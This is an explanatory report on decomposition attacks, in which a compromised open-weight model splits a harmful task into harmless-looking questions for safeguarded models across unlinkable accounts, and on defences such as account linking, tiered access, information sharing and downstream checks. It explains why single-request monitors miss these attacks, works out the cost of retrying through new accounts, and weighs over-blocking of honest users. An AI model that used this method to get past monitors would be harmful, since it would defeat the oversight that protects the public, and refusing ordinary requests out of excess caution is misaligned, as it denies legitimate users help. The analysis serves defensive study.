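The other policies are weaker evidence about how well good monitors could do. The four that used a language model as judge all used the same small model, with 2 billion parameters, and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests began with a long introduction, so this excerpt almost never included the actual question. TwinGate processed only the first 64 tokens. When the researchers removed a shared template and let TwinGate process more text, it detected the relevant content better but still could not distinguish the attacker's requests from matched ones.

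The design also largely guarantees the proof's conclusion. Because the researchers rotated the attacker's role among equivalent requests, no policy could learn which request belonged to the attacker. This is a fair way to study the two worlds, but it does not show how often real attackers and honest users make such similar requests. Brown and colleagues' original cross-account monitor did much better in its own trial, where the harmless traffic came from general coding and web tasks. Few of those users would have asked for the same pieces as the attacker, so similarity between requests was more useful evidence.

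### Wrongful blocks per million requests

A provider also needs to know how many honest requests a defence would block overall. Let s be the share of harmless requests that are of the matched kind, M the share of those that the defence blocks, and G the share of ordinary requests that it blocks. The total rate of wrongful blocks is

s × M + (1 − s) × G

If 10% of harmless requests are of the matched kind and a defence uses both limits in full, the rate is

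0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.1% + 0.45% = 0.55%

This means that in a million harmless requests, 5,500 are wrongly blocked: 1,000 of the 100,000 matched requests and 4,500 of the 900,000 ordinary ones.

The result depends heavily on s. In another test, on task families that the researchers had not used to tune the defences, the perfect list blocked 25.49% of the matched requests and no ordinary ones. In one of the study's simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of the harmless traffic. At that share, the perfect list would stop all single-attempt attacks and wrongly block about 155 requests in a million, far fewer than the 5,500 that the two limits allow in the first example.

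Sun and colleagues warn that such an average understates how much a defence harms honest users, because one honest user in the affected field would still lose about a quarter of their requests. They therefore limit M separately, which protects people such as security researchers, who may ask for the same fragments every day. But the proof does not dictate the 1% figure, and for a catastrophic kind of misuse, a provider could reasonably decide to block far more than 1% of requests in a narrow field, especially if it offered those users another way to get help. The provider would still have to recognise the dangerous fragments without Sun and colleagues' perfect list.

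### How far the assumptions hold

The harm to honest users from blocking fragments depends on how often they request the same ones. If a harmful task needs a fragment that no honest user ever requests, a provider can block the task by refusing that fragment, without affecting honest users. Blocking a fragment that several harmful tasks share can disrupt more than one of them. In the researchers' calculation, the loss from stopping every attack fell from 17.54% to 13.41% of matched requests when the tasks shared 80% of their fragments.

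The model also assumes the attacker can use new accounts that the provider cannot link to earlier ones. This is plausible for free accounts but less so where a provider checks customers carefully. The provider has a much better chance against an attacker who stays with one account, although the two-worlds argument can also apply within a shared account.

The attack success figures describe tasks that the compromised model could complete with help. Of the 491 screened tasks, it completed only 53.4% without a defence in place. The tasks were synthetic programming exercises, so the percentages are weak evidence about biology or about attacks that require practical skill outside the models.

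The narrower conclusion of the two-worlds proof still holds. When the visible requests are identical, a provider needs evidence from outside them. Sun and colleagues list reliable links between identities, reputation, payment records, privacy-preserving credentials, trusted reports of what happened afterwards, and information about who receives the answers. Some of these would show that accounts A, B and C belong to Xenia, and others would show where the three answers went. A provider can also make new accounts harder to get, limit the number of requests, or restrict what a user may do with an answer, for instance by letting a program run only in an environment the provider controls.

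## Measures that reach across providers and models

A provider cannot always tell from requests alone who is combining its model's answers with output from other sources, so defenders need other evidence or another point to intervene. Providers can link related accounts, verify customers' identities and share information with other companies. Developers of open-weight models can try to make those models harder to compromise. People outside the AI industry can check the finished result before it does harm.

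### Linking accounts

Linking accounts acts on the questions sent to the target model. A monitor can then read one person's whole history instead of several partial ones. The most detailed public account of how a provider does this comes from Anthropic, which says it identified with high confidence the three laboratories it accused of harvesting Claude's answers:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
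|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to the requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

The proof that requests alone are not enough assumes that an attacker's accounts look no more connected than strangers' accounts. These accounts did look connected, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same actors on their own services.

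The laboratories still collected millions of answers. One reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the harvesting requests with requests from unrelated customers. This makes linking accounts less useful, because linking all the reseller's accounts may make many people's questions look like one person's plan. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it missed or how many honest customers it wrongly linked, so its report shows that linking can work but not how often it does.

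A paired attack would also leave weaker traces. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. In the case that Russinovich and colleagues examined closely, Gemma-4-31B asked each target model three questions. That is too few to detect by looking for repeated prompts, although a shared payment card could still expose the attack.

Providers can also make new accounts more expensive. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a simulated attacker who could retry and adapt to refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 47.2% for one with a fixed plan. Charging for each new identity puts a price on those retries. Suppose a task needs n fragments, the provider blocks each attempt with probability b, and every attempt requires a new account that costs c. The attacker's expected cost is then

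n × c / (1 − b)

With five fragments, a 50% chance of blocking and accounts that cost $20 each, the cost is 5 × 20 / 0.5 = $200. If accounts are free, it is zero. A cost of $200 might deter someone who attempts many tasks for little gain, but it would probably not deter an intelligence service. Raising the chance of blocking to 90% would increase the cost to $1,000, but the provider would also block nine out of ten honest requests of the same kind.

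### Verified identity and tiered access

An identity check gives the provider a person or an organisation to attach the history to. It can also let the provider offer sensitive help only to customers it has approved. OpenAI started such a programme for computer security, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and describes these levels of access:

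| Level | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Usual safeguards, with help for work such as code review, threat modelling and repairing flaws |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several general models, but not on the most recent, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on recent models too, and access to specialised security models for authorised attack testing |

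Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI forbids customers to resell their access or share it with outsiders, and its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests only from approved network addresses. These rules make it harder to steal an approved account or run a reselling business like the one Anthropic found. They do less to stop an approved customer with bad intentions, though one who has proved their identity has more to lose.

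Tiered access does not stop pairing, because the compromised model sends requests that look like ordinary technical work, and the safeguarded model answers many of those at the standard access level, without approval. In the essay example, the school would check the identity of students who want help with writing, but the tutor would still explain poems to everyone.

It helps with this problem indirectly. A provider that tightens its standard safeguards usually turns away professional defenders along with attackers. If defenders can get help another way, the provider can refuse more borderline questions from everyone else without blocking the defenders' work. This works only if the refused questions are ones the compromised model needs answered and approval is quick enough that honest users don't give up.

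OpenAI's description of Daybreak covers eligibility and settings but gives no figures for its effect on misuse. The company could measure that effect by giving the same compromised model access to a standard account and then a Blue account, and comparing the uplift from each. It would also need to count the legitimate requests refused at each level. Without both numbers, Daybreak shows little more than that a large provider can run a tiered system.

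### Sharing signals between companies

If an attacker uses two companies' models, each company sees only its own part of the traffic. If one company bans the attacker, the others' services remain open. In principle, companies can address both problems by sharing information.

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025. They may share three kinds of information:

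- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
- threats, including suspected actors and technical signs of an attack
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving monitoring or testing their models.

The paired pattern does not fit these categories well. The forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and an attacker who asks harmless questions from an ordinary account does neither. A company could still report the method as a way around safeguards, or report the capability that a pair of models reached. It is less clear whether the agreement covers a list of one customer's innocent-looking questions, which another provider would need to see the whole attack.

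There is some evidence that members of the Frontier Model Forum have worked on this kind of request. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", meaning requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples outsiders could check and no count of attacks stopped.

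The forum's reach is also limited because its member list does not include xAI, whose Grok-4.3 was a target model in the Microsoft experiments, or Alibaba, which made one of the compromised models. The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

The companies have also begun to share signs that someone is harvesting their models' answers on a large scale. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part to Bloomberg, whose report appears in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Unnamed people cited in the report said the sharing remains limited because the companies are unsure what competition law allows. The companies probably cooperate partly because they have a commercial interest in stopping imitators. That interest is weaker when someone asks only a few harmless questions, which lose a provider no money.

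#### Competition and privacy law

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that much of the useful information sharing is already legal in the United States. A 2014 statement by the two federal competition agencies says that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust problems, unlike exchanges about prices, output, customers or business plans. A warning about a jailbreak or a fraudulent payment method resembles the technical kind. Joint decisions about release dates, technical standards or the conditions for using a model carry more antitrust risk, so an agreement among competitors to refuse the same fragments would probably need more care than a warning about one attacker.

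Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the large companies from new rivals. New guidance would only partly reassure the companies, because it would describe how the agencies intend to enforce the law but would not stop private parties from suing.

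The incidents and warnings of 2026 brought the companies into closer contact but did not settle the law. In September, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no exemption to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also want to set up their own standards body by early 2027. Such a body could choose common tests for pairs of models, though the companies have not announced this as one of its tasks.

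Meanwhile, Congress considered several proposals:

- Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to protect the sharing of information about cyber, biological and similar risks. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) says that it builds on the 2015 law on cyber-threat sharing.
- Latta, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a wider exemption that would also cover joint strategies to reduce security risks through delay.
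- Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a bill that would have a federal agency write guidance on answer harvesting.

Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents at the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

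Privacy law limits how companies can link one person's requests across providers. A technical description of a jailbreak need not identify anybody, but linking requests requires an identifier such as a payment detail or a network address. European law treats these as personal data when they relate to an identifiable person, so a company needs a lawful reason to share them and should share no more than that reason requires. Two companies can use cryptographic methods to find which payment identifiers they have in common without revealing the rest. These methods are much less suited to finding differently worded questions that are part of the same plan.

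### Making compromised models scarcer or less able

The pattern also fails if the attacker has no suitable compromised model. Developers of open-weight models can try to build refusals that survive further training, and sites that host models can remove altered versions. Both measures apply before the attacker queries the target model.

None of the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested kept a model as safe as it was at release. Russinovich and colleagues describe refusals in small open-weight models as easy to remove. A developer that releases a model's parameters should therefore assume that somebody will produce a version that does not refuse.

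Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, and a new owner cannot restore that knowledge by removing refusals. This helps less against a pair of models, because the target model supplies the missing knowledge. The compromised model mainly contributes planning skills, which it also uses to repair software or prepare a harmless experiment, so a developer could hardly remove them and still have a useful product. Leaving knowledge out still helps with any part of the task that the target model refuses to explain.

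Hosting sites can delete models that do not refuse harmful requests, or require people to identify themselves before downloading them. Deletion would make compromised models harder for casual users to find, but it would also take them away from researchers, who needed them to study how such models can be combined with safeguarded ones.

Neither measure affects copies people have already downloaded. Even if every new open-weight model resisted tampering perfectly, Gemma-4-31B would remain available, and the results it gets with help could still improve as better target models appear.

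Preventing more capable compromised models from appearing would still help, because the compromised model's skill has limited the results in most experiments. But prevention fails if even one developer releases a capable model that doesn't resist tampering. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of releasing only models that resist tampering, and their choices were independent, the chance that all ten did so would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

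### Controls after the answer

Some controls work whichever models took part. Suppose the school asks every student to discuss the essay with a teacher before it counts. The teacher does not need to know whether the tutor, the laptop or an older brother helped. If the pair produces a passing essay 40% of the time, the weaker model alone does so 5% of the time, and the interview catches 90% of ghostwritten essays, the success rates fall to 4% and 0.5%. In general, a check that stops a share d of finished attempts leaves

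success rate × (1 − d)

and reduces the uplift by the same factor, here from 35 points to 3.5. This assumes that the check is equally good at catching both kinds of essay. A student who has read the tutor's explanations might do better in the interview, and then the uplift would shrink less.

The equivalent for software is to inspect code before running it and to limit what it can access. A company that tests outside code for security flaws can catch a planted flaw without knowing which model wrote it. Repairing known flaws is even more effective, because an attack on a repaired flaw fails no matter which models were combined to produce it. Daybreak could therefore contribute more by helping defenders find and repair flaws than by keeping attackers out.

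A provider can apply a similar control by running code in its own environment instead of giving it to the user. The provider can then see what the code does, which gives it evidence that was not in the request. This is practical only for some products, because many programmers need the code itself and the control does not work on explanations that a person reads on a screen.

In biology, the control comes when someone orders materials. Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer. Even a good written plan does not by itself get an order past that check. The experiments on paired models tested only written answers, so their biology and chemistry scores don't measure how often such a check would stop the next step. Screening has gaps because not every supplier does it and each one sees only its own orders, much as an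 AI provider sees only its own requests.

These controls take time and money, some of it from honest customers. They also exist only where there is something to inspect, such as a laboratory or special materials. Manipulative posts need neither, so the remaining check is whatever the social media company does about them.

### The case for broad monitoring and the objections to it

The argument for broad monitoring is that a split task can be detected only by someone who sees the parts together. Russinovich and colleagues want defences to track where answers came from across different requests and to consider what those answers make possible in combination. They warn that simply tightening the filters on single requests would block much legitimate technical help. On this view, a provider that knows more about each customer can refuse fewer people.

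The privacy objection is that the provider would have to know more about everyone to find a few attackers. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, often because they do not want to ask a person. Linking can identify individuals, as when Anthropic's investigation traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Few people will object in that case, but the same tools could identify a journalist's source or a political dissident, and a government could demand the results.

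Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If one member of the Frontier Model Forum wrongly flags a student and the other five act on the warning, the student loses access to all six companies' models. A customer can appeal to a company that made its own decision, but may never learn that a decision was based on another company's warning.

Security work and monitoring also conflict over data storage. Some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests, because those requests describe weaknesses in their own systems. A monitor that analyzes requests together has to store some information about them, and a record of many companies' unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero data retention by default, and customers who use that arrangement with GPT-6 Cyber must also set up what the company calls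 Private Safety Processing.

Researchers and students outside large organisations would lose the most from identity checks. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most. The tighter checks are reasonable, but they make access harder for the people these programmes are meant to help. Some of them would turn to open-weight models, where no provider sees their requests.

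A trusted body could check a person once and issue a credential that proves to each provider that the user is one person with one account, without revealing a name. The provider could then read that person's requests together without needing to know who they were. If the credential looked different to each provider, nobody could use it to track the person across services. This would protect honest users but leave attacks spread over several providers undetected.

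A provider could keep long histories and require verified identity for only a small part of biology or chemistry, and leave most conversations alone, if less related answers help a compromised model as little in other fields as they did in the chemistry experiments. Monitoring would be harder to keep narrow for hacking, where the useful fragments are ordinary programming questions, so the provider would have to monitor much of what software developers ask every day.
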